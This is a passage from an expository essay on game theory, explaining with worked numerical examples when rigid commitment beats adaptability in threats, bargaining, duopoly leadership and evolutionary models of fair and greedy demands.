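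A reputation also takes time to build, and the target may not survive that long. Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies repeated games in which the players' actions affect the chance that play ends for good. For example, an entrant may drive the monopolist out of the market. Even a very patient player may gain nothing from a reputation in such games, because too few periods remain to benefit from it. A target is in a similar position if refusing the first threat would ruin him.

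Luo finds that reputation works again if the chance of survival is high enough to make the tough strategy worthwhile and if opponents with the same beliefs about the long-lived player act in the same way. Without the second condition, the long-lived player does very badly in some equilibria.

### Why a small visible bias can pay

Distorted preferences can also help a player. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove that in almost every game of a certain class, a player does better with some visible distortion of his preferences, such as spite, altruism or overconfidence, than by maximising his true payoff. The player still chooses a best response, but according to the distorted preferences.

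In their example, two players each choose a number, *x* for the first and *y* for the second. The first player's true payoff is (*a* − *by* − *x*)*x*, and the second player's is the same with *x* and *y* exchanged. If *a* is 30 and *b* is 0.5, each chooses 12 in equilibrium and gets 144.

Now suppose the first player is overconfident and acts as if *a* were 31.5. The second player sees this and responds. In the new equilibrium, the first player chooses 12.8 and the second cuts back to 11.8. The first player's true payoff rises to 144.64, while the second player's falls to 139.24.

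The gain is the sum of two effects. If the second player had stayed at 12, choosing 12.8 would have lowered the first player's payoff by 0.64, but her retreat raises it by 1.28. For a very small bias, the first effect almost vanishes because the payoff curve is smooth and nearly flat near its peak. The effect of the other player's reaction shrinks more slowly, so some small bias in the right direction always raises the first player's payoff unless the other player doesn't react or her reaction doesn't affect him. Heifetz and colleagues show that such exceptions are rare.

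The proof relies on calculus, so players must choose from a continuous range of actions, and the equilibrium must lie away from the ends of that range. Players must not choose at random in equilibrium, and each must be able to see the other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which a bias still benefits the player who has it when players see each other's preferences with some noise. They also cite several models in which players who maximise their true payoffs do best when preferences are completely hidden.

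The threat game falls outside the theorem because the target can only pay or refuse. Suppose he has a bias against paying threateners that makes paying feel like losing an extra 1. He would still rather pay than lose 6, so the threatener treats him like any other adaptive target. If paying feels like losing an extra 3, he would rather refuse. A threatener who can see this leaves him alone, and he keeps 10. In this game, the bias has no effect until it is worth more than 2, when it protects him as well as a binding commitment would.

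The theorem also applies to the agents Schelling's bargainers send. Heifetz and colleagues note that in almost every game of this class, a player would gain by hiring some agent whose preferences differ from his own.

A biased player has this advantage over an unbiased one, but it may disappear if both are biased. If both players act as if *a* were 31.5, each chooses 12.6 and gets 139.86, less than the 144 each gets without the bias. When *b* is −0.5, each player benefits from the other's effort, and unbiased players get 400 each while two equally overconfident players get 409.5 each. A visible bias can therefore help one player exploit another, but it can also encourage both to do more for each other.

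### When freedom to propose weakens a punishment

The members of the Antarctic Treaty decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models this kind of bargaining and finds that the freedom to make new proposals can undermine an agreement.

In the game, two members take turns making proposals. Each proposal has a size *x* between 0 and 1. If it passes, the proposer gains *x* and the other member loses *x*. The other member can veto it, but she loses *c* if she does. If she thinks only about the current round, she will let through any proposal of size up to *c*.

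The members can support larger demands by threatening to end their cooperation. Suppose that after a veto or an unexpected proposal, they pass only empty measures from then on, worth 0 to both. A member who gives way now loses *x*, but she will gain *x* when her turn comes. If she values each round at δ times the one before, her total loss from cooperating is *x*/(1 + δ). She prefers this to a veto as long as *x* is no more than *c*(1 + δ). With *c* at 0.5 and δ at 0.8, demands of up to 0.9 can pass.

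The difficulty arises if the members ever have to carry out the punishment. The proposer is supposed to offer an empty measure and get 0, but she could propose 0.5 instead. The other member would let it through, since she would also lose 0.5 by vetoing it and the future would be the same either way. The proposer would therefore gain 0.5 by abandoning the punishment, so the threat of it isn't credible and can't support demands of 0.9. The members can still agree on 0.5 in each round.

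van Elteren and Kleshnina identify several rules that would restore the punishment. The members could allow only two proposals, the usual demand and the empty measure. They could set a minimum size above 0.5 for any proposal with real content, or charge at least 0.5 for departing from the prescribed one. Each rule removes the profitable alternative to punishing, much as the binding device in the threat game stops the threatener from backing down. The restricted menu has a risk of its own. If the members stop tying their behaviour to what happened before, a demand of 0.9 no longer passes, and because the menu has no smaller demand on it, only empty measures get through.

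The rules help one member at the other's expense, because the proposer always gains exactly what the other member loses. The member who proposes first gains 0.5 over the whole game with demands of 0.9, but about 0.28 with demands of 0.5. Freedom to make new proposals therefore hurts the first proposer and helps the member who has to give way first. Van Elteren and Kleshnina tested only this punishment, so another arrangement might support larger demands without restricting what the members can propose.

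## When do adaptive players do better than rigid ones?

A rigid player who always refuses escapes threats because a threatener who expects a refusal would rather leave him alone. In a game where one player's loss is always the other's gain, the threatener has no such reason to hold back, and a player who visibly fixes his action only makes himself easier to beat.

### Pure conflict

In matching pennies, the coin game from the previous section, a player who visibly shows heads every time always loses. Even if he shows heads only 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this shows tails every time and wins 60% of the rounds. If the loser of each round pays the winner 1, she gains 0.2 per round on average. He breaks even only by showing heads and tails equally often.

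Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, a player who chooses the probabilities of his actions well can announce them in advance without losing anything. But he gains nothing by announcing them, because the opponent can hold him to the same average payoff either way. Threats are impossible in these games because carrying out a threat hurts both sides, and in a zero-sum game whatever hurts one player benefits the other. In bargaining, both sides lose if they fail to agree, and a rigid player has an advantage because the other side wants to avoid that loss.

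### Two markets

In some games, a visible leader gains a little and an adaptive follower gains more. This can depend on details such as whether two competing firms choose quantities or prices. Production costs nothing in both markets below.

In the first market, the firms choose quantities, and the price is 12 minus their total output. A firm earns the most by producing half the difference between 12 and its rival's output. If both choose at once, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm visibly commits to producing 6, an adaptive rival produces 3, and the price falls to 3.

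In the second market, the firms sell similar products and choose prices. Each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. To find its best price, a firm adds 12 to its rival's price and divides by 4. If both choose at once, each charges 4, sells 8 and earns 32. If one firm chooses first, this leader does best to charge about 4.29, and the follower then charges about 4.07.

| Market | Leader earns | Follower earns | Each earns if they move together |
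|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Prices | 32.1 | 33.2 | 32 |

In the quantity market, the follower responds to the leader's larger output by producing less, which leaves more of the market to the leader. In the price market, the follower responds to the leader's higher price by raising its own. This helps the leader, but the follower raises its price by less and takes some of the leader's customers.

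In van Damme and Hurkens's (2004) *Endogenous price leadership*, both firms would earn about 33.1 if the follower copied the leader's price of 4.29. The follower can do slightly better by undercutting the leader and charging 4.07, which leaves the leader with only 32.1. The leader still earns more than the 32 it would get if both firms moved together, because it could have secured that 32 by charging 4. Van Damme and Hurkens cite several papers from the 1980s for this result, including one by Esther Gal-Or. In 1985, she showed that between identical firms, the leader earns more if best replies slope downwards, as they do for quantities, and the follower earns more if they slope upwards.

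A price leader therefore gains about 0.14 by committing, but would gain about eight times as much if its rival committed instead. Schelling made a similar point in 1956, writing that price leadership "may be an unprofitable distinction" that small firms avoid and the large firm has to accept.

Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved that the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both players moved at the same time. The result holds for symmetric games with a single symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which a player who gives the best reply either always gains or always loses when the other player chooses a higher number.

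The reason, at least when best replies change smoothly, is how each firm's choice affects its rival's profit. In the price market, a firm earns more when its rival charges more. If the leader charges more than the equilibrium price of 4, the follower replies with a lower price than the leader's. The follower then earns more than the leader, because it makes its best reply to a higher price than the leader faces. If the leader charged less than 4, the follower would earn less than its equilibrium profit of 32. In the quantity market, a firm earns less when its rival produces more. The leader produces more than the equilibrium quantity of 4, so the follower earns less than its equilibrium profit of 16.

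*Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (2010) extends the analysis to games such as contests, where a player's optimal effort may rise and then fall as the rival tries harder. It finds that the advantage of moving first or second depends only on how each player's choice affects the other's payoff.

In an earlier version of the follower paper, von Stengel (2003) pointed out that it's hard to say who will lead, because both players want to lead in some of these games and both want to follow in others. Van Damme and Hurkens study this problem for firms that set prices. Each firm can set its price early, where the other will see it, or wait. If both wait, they choose at the same time and each earns less than a leader would, so this is not an equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens then give the firms different costs and ask which one takes the greater risk by waiting. The high-cost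 firm gains more from following, so it waits and the low-cost firm leads. They had earlier found that the low-cost firm also leads when firms choose quantities, so it gets the better role with quantities and the worse role with prices.

Uncertainty about the rival's price makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the rival is equally likely to charge 2 or 6. A firm that must set its price before knowing the rival's does best by charging 4, which earns it 32 on average. A firm that waits can charge 3.5 if the rival charges 2 and 4.5 if the rival charges 6, and it earns 32.5 on average. The more the rival's price varies, the more the waiting firm gains from adapting.

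### When both sides bind themselves

Leading in the quantity market is profitable only if the other firm follows. If both firms commit to producing 6, the price falls to 0 and neither earns anything. Economists call this fight for leadership a Stackelberg war, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described the problem in 1934.

Schelling's buyer and seller run the same risk when each sends a binding letter before receiving the other's. If each signs with 60% probability, which leaves the other indifferent between signing and not signing, the house goes unsold 36% of the time because both have signed. On average, each gains $1,600, compared with $2,500 if neither had been able to bind himself.

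Myerson gives a more extreme example, in which two people each decide whether to claim an asset worth 99. If both claim it, they fight, and each loses 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each claims the asset 99% of the time, they fight 98% of the time, and their average payoff is 0. If both understand that one of them owns the asset, the owner claims it and the other defers. When both players can be rigid, rigidity helps a player only if both expect the same one to give way.

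### When nobody knows what backing down will cost

A negotiator can't withdraw a signed letter, but he can often back down from a public demand if he accepts some loss. When he makes the demand, he may not know how large that loss will be. Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this situation in 1982, and Dutta restates it more simply in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011).

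Two players each demand a share of 10. If the demands are compatible, the players share the money. If not, each player finds out what it would cost him to back down. With probability *q*, the cost is more than 10, so he won't back down. Otherwise it is 0, and he can back down freely. Each player then either sticks to his demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves him. If both stick, both get 0. In Crawford's version, each player learns only his own cost. Dutta also considers a version in which both costs become public.

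In the public version, modest demands may not last. Suppose both players plan to demand 5, but one considers demanding 9.9. If he turns out to be free, he can still accept the 5 the other left him, so he loses nothing. If he is stuck, he gets 9.9 when the other player is free and 0 when the other is stuck too. With *q* at 0.4, this averages 5.94, which is more than 5. Whenever *q* is below one half, a large enough demand beats 5 in this way. Unequal shares are even less stable, because the player due less than 5 has less to lose.

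Dutta proves that in both versions, if *q* is below one half, every equilibrium has some risk of disagreement. When costs stay private, there is also an equilibrium, for any *q*, in which the players disagree with probability *q*². If *q* is 0.4, they lose the whole 10 in 16% of cases. Players who are unlikely to get stuck may therefore be more tempted to make aggressive demands than players who are likely to, because a stuck player can still expect the other to be free.

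Dutta's example of costs that became public is the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. The two sides made incompatible demands before they knew which side the public would support. Hazare attracted so many supporters that he would have lost credibility with them if he had retreated. The government had less support to lose and eventually backed down.

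### When the cost of backing down is known

If both sides know in advance what a retreat would cost, rigidity can affect the division without causing a breakdown. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) studies two bargainers who each claim a share and can later accept less at a cost. Under certain assumptions about these costs, the game has a single equilibrium, and a player's share rises with his own marginal cost of retreat (the cost of giving up slightly more).

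Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, obtains a similar result from a game with just two stages, demands and then a choice between sticking and accepting. When a player's cost is proportional to how far he retreats, the possible equilibrium divisions of 10 are:

| First player's cost per unit conceded | Second player's cost per unit conceded | First player's share |
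|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.0 to 8.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 7.3 to 7.6 |

A player benefits from being costlier to move, but neither side gains an advantage if both costs rise together. As the costs become very large, the range of divisions shrinks to a single one, in which each player's share is proportional to that player's cost.

The first player can't take everything, because a large demand makes the second player less willing to back down. Suppose they are dividing 10 units, and backing down carries a penalty of 1 per unit conceded. If the first player demands 8, hoping the second will ask for 2, she can ask for 4.5 instead. The demands then exceed the total by 2.5. Backing down would give her 2 minus a penalty of 2.5, which is worse than no deal, so she refuses. The first player gives in, because backing down leaves him with 5.5 minus 2.5, or 3.

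This effect can also remove the risk of disagreement when costs are uncertain. Dutta (2011) considers costs that can take any value in a range, which both players learn with a slight error after making their demands. No equilibrium involves disagreement if both players face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. In the second case, they can settle on equal shares. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) extends the analysis to bargaining with no fixed end. The players either agree at once or start with incompatible demands and reach a deal later, after a costly concession.

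### When commitments are cheap

*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, two negotiators can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. In a simplified version, the players bargain over a sum of 10, and each either commits to demanding all of it or stays free. Two free players split the money evenly, while a committed player gets all of it when facing a free one.

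In one kind of equilibrium, one player commits and the other doesn't. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player commits with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between committing and not committing. If committing costs 0.1, that probability is 98%, so both commit and clash 96% of the time. A lower cost would make clashes more common. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the only workable alternative to conflict is a relationship in which one side has much more authority.

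A year later they added the possibility that a commitment fails by chance, in which case the player is free again. If each attempt succeeds half the time, the first player's average payoffs, before subtracting the small cost of an attempt, are:

| First player | Second player attempts to commit | Second player stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to commit | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Stays free | 2.5 | 5 |

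The payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by attempting to commit, whatever the other does, but if both attempt it, they get 3.75 each instead of the 5 they would get if neither did. Making commitments less reliable has removed the equilibria in which one player gives way, because attempting to commit is now worthwhile even against an opponent who does the same.

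The small cost of committing discourages modest commitments, because a commitment is worth making only if it conflicts with the other side's demand. If a player expects the other to commit to 6, he gains nothing by committing to 4. Without committing, he would still get 4 if the other's commitment holds, and could get 5 if it fails.

Dutta objects that Ellingsen and Miettinen assume how often commitments succeed instead of deriving it from the players' choices. In their model, a greedy demand doesn't make the other side any firmer. That assumption may suit a negotiator whose instructions depend on people at home who pay little attention to the other side's offer. Dutta's approach suits a negotiator who decides for himself whether an offer is good enough to make up for what he loses by retreating.

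In a 2014 model without a deadline, Ellingsen and Miettinen let commitments wear off at random. The negotiators start with incompatible demands and wait until one commitment lapses. The player whose commitment lapsed then accepts the other's terms. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal these terms are.

Laboratory participants were less aggressive than such models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide €12 in an ultimatum game. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, both players could first bind themselves to a minimum share, at no cost and with no risk that the commitment would fail.

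The proposer had nothing to gain by committing herself, since she would see the responder's commitment before making her offer. If the responder committed to €7, an uncommitted proposer could offer €7 and keep €5, but a proposer who had committed to €6 would get only €2. Chlaß and Miettinen therefore predicted that proposers would stay uncommitted and that responders would commit to €10.

Both sides tended to commit to about half. By the late rounds, they wasted almost none of the money, whereas the ultimatum game without commitments still produced costly refusals. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this. The even split also gave both players an obvious demand to commit to without clashing, which they might not have had if they had disagreed about what was fair.

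### More than two parties

With three or more parties, a rigid player may delay the agreement or be left out of it. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, find that which of these happens depends on the voting rule. In each round of their game, every player can declare that he will reject any share below some threshold. Each declaration holds with a fixed probability. A player drawn at random then proposes a division, not bound by his own declaration, and the others vote. If the proposal fails, the players try again in the next round, but they are impatient, so a later agreement is worth less to them.

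Suppose three players are dividing 10, declarations hold 80% of the time, and the players value the next round at 90% of the current one. If two votes are enough, the proposer needs only one other player's vote and picks the player who will accept less. A player who insists on more than he could expect by waiting risks getting nothing, so the players undercut each other until the declarations no longer matter. They agree immediately, and each gets a third of the money on average.

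If all three players have to agree, there is an equilibrium in which each declares that he will accept no less than about 4.9. When both responders' declarations hold, the proposer would keep only about 0.2 by meeting them, so he waits for another round, which is worth about 2.5 to him. Each round ends without agreement 64% of the time, and each player's average payoff falls from 3.3 to about 2.8.

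In another, milder equilibrium, each player insists on 3.5 and they always agree. If one responder's declaration fails, the proposer keeps an extra 0.5, which the other responder could have captured by insisting on 4. But insisting on 4 would lose that responder 0.5 if the first declaration holds, so it is worthwhile only if the declaration will probably fail. The equilibrium therefore requires declarations to hold at least half the time.

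Larger groups have more trouble agreeing under unanimity. In the most aggressive equilibrium with five players, at least three of the four responders' declarations have to fail before anyone can agree. If each declaration again has an 80% chance of holding, this happens in fewer than 3% of rounds. Miettinen and Vanberg show that any rule short of unanimity solves the problem in their model, even one that requires all but one player to agree.

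The paper connects the result to organisations such as NATO, where one member can block a decision. Before Finland and Sweden applied to join, Turkey's president made public statements that observers interpreted as an attempt to win concessions from the United States and other members. Under majority rule, the other members could have gone ahead without Turkey. By design, the model leaves out the main argument for unanimity, that it protects members from decisions that harm them.

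### Demands fixed too early

Schelling warned that a bargainer may commit to demanding more than the other side can concede. This risk is greatest when he fixes his demand before anyone knows how much there will be to share. Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 20. Two adaptive players who wait until they know the amount and then split it evenly average 5 each.

A rigid player who demands 10 in advance gets it when the surplus is at least 10 and nothing otherwise, so he also averages 5. No other fixed demand does better. Demanding 6 or 14, for example, would average 4.2. His adaptive partner now averages only 2.5, and another 2.5 is lost when deals fail.

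Rigidity is an advantage again if the surplus is easier to predict. If it always lies between 8 and 12, the rigid player can demand 8 and be sure of getting it from an adaptive partner. But two rigid players can fail to reach a deal even when both make modest demands. If each demands 5, which is half the average surplus, they get nothing whenever the surplus falls below 10. This happens half the time, so each averages 2.5. Two adaptive players would split the surplus wherever it fell in this range.

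A player can avoid this problem by insisting on a fraction of the surplus instead of a fixed amount, as long as both sides can see how large the surplus is. Someone who always demands 60% is rigid towards other players but still adapts to the size of the surplus.

A commitment may also collapse when circumstances change. Miettinen and Vanberg give the example of a country that bases its position in climate talks on emissions per person. If new evidence shows that its own emissions are much higher than it thought, the principle no longer supports its position, and its negotiators have an excuse to compromise. Such loopholes allow some agreements that would otherwise fail, but they also make aggressive commitments less risky.

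### Which games reward rigidity?

In the two markets, the result depends on whether the leader's commitment also helps the follower. A price leader gains by charging more, which helps its rival, so the adaptive follower does better than the leader. But a quantity leader gains by producing more, which hurts its rival.

A binding threat is like the quantity leader's commitment. Once the threat is made, paying is the adaptive target's best option, but he would have preferred that the threatener had not committed. The advantages of moving second in a price market therefore don't protect him.

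Threats and rigid demands also differ in how much a player loses if the other side refuses. A player who could get 5 from an even split but insists on 9 gains on average only if the other side gives in more than five times in nine. In the pay-4-or-lose-6 game, the threatener risks only 1 to gain 4, so she gains on average if the target pays more than one time in five. Uncertainty about what the other side can or will concede is therefore a stronger reason to stay flexible for someone who has a good bargain to lose than for someone who would lose little by carrying out a threat.

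## Which kind of player spreads through a population?

A rigid player's payoff depends on whom he meets, and that changes as successful types become more common. In the replicator dynamics, the standard model of this feedback in evolutionary game theory, the share of players using a strategy grows at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff. *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?* (Weibull, 1998) explains that strategies may spread because successful players have more offspring, or because people repeat what has worked or copy others. None of these processes requires players to reason about the game. The average payoff can fall while strategies with above-average payoffs spread, as it does when defectors take over a population of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma.

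Most of the models below assume that players can see each other's types, since evolution works differently when types are hidden.

### A population of rocks

Suppose players in a large population meet in random pairs, and a share *x* of them are rocks that each demand 9 out of 10. Rocks get nothing from each other, so a rock earns 9(1 − *x*) on average. An adaptive player gets 1 against a rock and 5 against another adaptive player, so it earns 5 − 4*x* on average.

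When rocks are rare, they earn almost 9 and adaptive players earn about 5, so the rocks spread. When nine players in ten are rocks, they earn 0.9 and adaptive players earn 1.4, so the rocks decline. The shares balance when 80% of players are rocks (*x* = 0.8). Everyone then earns 1.8, compared with 5 in a population without rocks, because 64% of meetings are between two rocks, who both earn nothing.

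Even this balance doesn't last if greedier rocks can appear. A rock demanding 10 would earn 2 in this population, as long as adaptive players still give way when they have nothing to gain by refusing. The same thing happens at every lower demand above 5:

| Rocks' demand | Share of rocks at the balance | Everyone's payoff | Payoff of a new rock demanding 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4.8 | 5.6 |
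| 7 | 40% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 60% | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 80% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Rigid players make deals only with adaptive players, so those who take the most from each deal earn the most. Once rigid players demanding 10 have spread, adaptive players get nothing from most meetings, so they decline too. The population approaches a state in which everyone demands 10 and nobody gets anything. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) likewise finds that tough bargaining can survive in a two-stage version of the demand game, and that players may waste almost the whole surplus.

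Evolution can lead to behaviour that isn't a Nash equilibrium, even though economists often defend the assumption that people play rationally by arguing that trial and error weeds out bad strategies. For example, two rocks that both demand 9 are not in a Nash equilibrium, since either would gain by demanding 1. By always demanding 9, a rock gets 1 less than it could against another rock, but 4 more than an even split against an adaptive player. *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players* (Banerjee and Weibull, 1993) discusses other examples of this, in which some players condition their choice on the opponent's type.

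### Why most players must insist on half

The slide towards 10 starts from a population where no one resists greedy demands. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) studied a population that could contain both rigid and adaptive players. The rigid players could make any fixed demand, from nothing to the whole surplus. The adaptive players recognise their opponents, taking whatever a rigid player leaves and splitting the surplus evenly with another adaptive player.

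Ellingsen found that the rigid players who survive are the ones who demand exactly half, called fair players. A fair player earns 5 against either another fair player or an adaptive one. Everyone earns 5 in any population made up of only these two types.

The mix of fair and adaptive players matters when a greedy rock appears, because fair players refuse its demand and adaptive players accept it. If a share *f* of the population is fair, a rock demanding 10 earns 10(1 − *f*). This is less than 5 only if *f* is greater than one half, so fair players must be in the majority to keep such rocks from spreading. The rest can be adaptive. Rigid players who demand less than half are not a threat, because they always earn less than 5.

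These populations are only neutrally stable, so a small group of newcomers can't earn more than the existing players but may earn as much. No population in Ellingsen's model meets the stricter standard that Weibull describes, evolutionary stability, which requires newcomers to earn less. For example, an adaptive newcomer to a population of fair players earns 5 like everyone else, so selection neither removes him nor helps him spread.

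Adaptive players are safe in such a population because the fair players make greed unprofitable. Against a rigid player who demands 9, a fair player gets 0 and an adaptive player gets 1, so the fair player gives up 1 to maintain a deterrent that protects both of them. Adaptive players also do better against someone who asks for too little. If a rigid player demands 4, an adaptive player takes 6, while a fair player takes only 5. An adaptive player does at least as well as a fair one against every opponent, so occasional newcomers tend to increase the adaptive share of the population. If that share grows beyond one half, greedy rigid players can invade.

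### When the surplus varies

Ellingsen derived the even split by assuming that the size of the surplus is certain. He found that in noisy enough environments, adaptive players coexist in equilibrium with greedy rigid ones, and some meetings end in conflict. In a 1995 version of the paper, he explained that "flexibility attracts greediness".

For example, suppose the surplus is equally likely to be any amount between 4 and 16, and only adaptive players adjust their demands to it. As in the earlier example of a varying surplus, two rigid players who each demand 5 average only 2.5. An adaptive player who meets one of them takes what is left and averages about 5.04, so adaptive players spread.

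When almost everyone is adaptive, adaptive players average 5 each. A rock demanding 8 gets 8 from an adaptive player whenever the surplus is at least that large, which happens two thirds of the time. Such rocks therefore average 5.33, so they also spread. They stop spreading when they reach one ninth of the population, because two rocks never reach a deal, while an adaptive player still averages 2.67 against a rock. At that point everyone earns an average of 4.74, and about 8% of meetings end without a deal. If demands must be whole numbers, no other fixed demand does as well in this population.

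A little uncertainty about the surplus may not be enough to bring adaptive players back. Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, reports that with some perturbation of the surplus, the stable population in Ellingsen's model consists only of fair players.

### How the even split breaks down

Ellingsen's analysis shows that a population with a fair majority can resist a small invasion, but not that it will keep its fair majority. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) tested whether it would, using computer simulations of 100 agents who bargained in random pairs for 50,000 periods. Each agent either demanded a fixed number of tenths of the surplus or used the adaptive strategy. Agents occasionally copied the strategies of agents who had earned high payoffs, with a 1% chance each time of getting a random strategy instead.

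When Dawid and Dermietzel left out the adaptive strategy, almost all the agents soon demanded half and kept doing so. This result held when they changed how the agents copied each other. When they included the adaptive strategy, the even split still emerged and often lasted a long time, but it repeatedly broke down.

In one run, almost all the agents were fair until shortly before period 20,000. A few mutations then produced adaptive agents, which spread partly because rigid agents who demanded only 20% of the surplus briefly appeared. The rest of the spread was due to chance, since fair and adaptive agents earned the same when no other types were present. The adaptive share could therefore grow without any change in how agents divided the surplus.

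Around period 23,000, mutations produced a small group of agents who demanded everything. By then there were enough adaptive agents to make this demand very profitable, and it spread until both the fair and the adaptive agents had disappeared. Agents then disagreed in almost every meeting and earned close to nothing. Average demands stayed well above half for almost 10,000 periods. At one period per day, the breakdown would have lasted about 27 years, though Dawid and Dermietzel suggest that a period might represent less than a day.

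The collapse is so complete because fair and adaptive agents both get nothing from a rock that demands everything. As these rocks spread, they reduce both types' payoffs equally, so selection doesn't restore the fair majority. If 60% of the non-rock agents are adaptive, a rock that demands 10 earns 6 for every 5 that a fair or adaptive agent earns, however common the rocks have become. If only 40% are adaptive, the rock earns 4 for every 5 and dies out. A small change in the mix of fair and adaptive agents can therefore determine whether everyone gets half or almost everyone gets nothing.

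The even split returned only after periods in which some rigid agents demanded more than half and others demanded exactly what was left, such as 7 and 3. Adaptive agents returned because they do well against such opponents, and greedy agents followed. This cycle continued until a population of fair agents happened to emerge.

The damage also depended on how the agents copied each other. In most of the simulations, an agent looked at a random group of agents and copied the one with the highest average payoff. The table shows the average distance of demands from an even split of a surplus of 10, for different group sizes. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

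| When agents changed strategy | Best of 5 agents | Best of 30 agents | Best of all 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together, every 50 periods | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| All together, every 5 periods | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| At separate times, every 50 periods on average | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| At separate times, every 5 periods on average | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Larger groups usually raised average earnings. When the agents all changed strategy together every 50 periods, average earnings rose from about 3.0 out of a possible 5 with groups of 5 to 4.6 when everyone copied the best agent. The even split broke down more often in that case. In a population of fair agents, two simultaneous mutations could be enough to start a breakdown, if one produced an adaptive agent and the other a modest agent for it to exploit. But the whole population also switched quickly from one demand to the next, so it soon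 returned to an even split.

Carpenter (2002), in *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining*, had earlier simulated a population that included adaptive agents and found fewer problems. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, these simulations usually stayed close to the replicator dynamics, and reached the even split if enough agents were fair. Carpenter used 1,000 agents and no mutations, and made each strategy's share of the next period's population proportional to its average payoff. Once greedy agents had died out, they could not return, and nothing could change the mix of fair and adaptive agents. Dawid and Dermietzel's result is therefore more relevant to populations in which people keep trying new strategies.

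### Adapting to what others usually demand

In Ellingsen's model, adaptive players recognise their particular opponent. People may instead adapt to what they have seen others do. In Khan's model, each player looks at a sample of demands from the previous period and responds according to some rule. Khan allows almost any rule. The main restriction is that if everyone in the sample demanded the same amount, say 7 out of 10, the player must demand either 7 or the remaining 3. Players sometimes also draw on the demands of others who follow the same rule.

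Khan proves that no rule, or mix of rules, is stable in the strict sense, and that a population is neutrally stable only if everyone demands exactly half. Its members may still follow rules that respond to past play, but since past play never varies, they behave as if they were rigid. Someone observing a steady even split could tell whether the players are adaptive or rigid only if somebody's demand changed.

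The amount of past behaviour that people observe can also affect who gets more. Dawid and Dermietzel describe a 1993 model by Peyton Young in which two groups respond to samples of earlier demands and occasionally make mistakes. In the long run, the groups settle on one division of the surplus, which depends on how large a sample each group sees. If the groups are identical, they split the surplus evenly.

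### When the slower side gains more

A whole population can also be rigid in the sense that it changes slowly. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) studied two species that benefit from each other but would each prefer a larger share of the benefits. They found that the species that evolves more slowly could gain more. They called this the Red King effect, in contrast to the Red Queen effect, the advantage that biologists often expect from faster evolution.

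Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) set out the game in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*. Members of each species can be selfish or generous. If one player is selfish and the other generous, the selfish player gets 2 and the generous player gets 1. Two selfish players get 0 each, and two generous players get *k* each. When *k* is between 1 and 2, the payoffs have the same order as in Chicken.

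Suppose *k* is 1.5. Members of one species then do better by being selfish only if fewer than a third of the other species are selfish. If half of each species starts out selfish, both evolve towards generosity, but the faster species is the first to have fewer than a third of its members selfish. Members of the slower species then do better by being selfish, so the slower species becomes selfish and gets 2, while the faster one stays generous and gets 1.

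The faster species can also win. If almost everyone in both species starts out generous, selfish individuals do better in both, and the faster species becomes selfish first. But with *k* at 1.5, fewer starting points lead to this result. If the faster species fully adjusts before the slower one changes at all, the slower species gets its preferred outcome from two thirds of the possible starting points.

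In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare this with bargaining, arguing that a slowly evolving species can commit to threats because it can't change its behavior quickly. It doesn't have to plan this, since the fast species adapts before the slow one can change. But unlike Schelling's house buyer, the slow species can't choose what it is committed to, so being slow works against it if it starts out generous.

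The result also depends on *k*. If *k* is 0.5, selfish players do better as long as fewer than 60% of the other species are selfish. Both species therefore evolve towards selfishness more often, and the faster one becomes selfish first. The very slow species then gets its preferred outcome from only 40% of starting points.

Veller and colleagues found that the advantage may not last even when *k* is large. In their model, rare mutations eventually move the two species from one outcome to the other, so the starting point stops mattering. A species can evolve faster because it has shorter generations, more mutations, a larger population or stronger selection. When *k* is large, the species with the larger population or stronger selection does better in the long run, while differences in generation length and mutation rate have no effect. When *k* is small, a larger population and stronger selection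 help at first but hurt in the long run. These long-run results assume that mutations are very rare and that the species differ in only one respect.

Veller and colleagues find that faster evolution is an advantage when two species' interests are completely opposed, as a host's and a parasite's may be. Their game for this case has the same structure as matching pennies, in which a player who visibly commits to one action also does badly.

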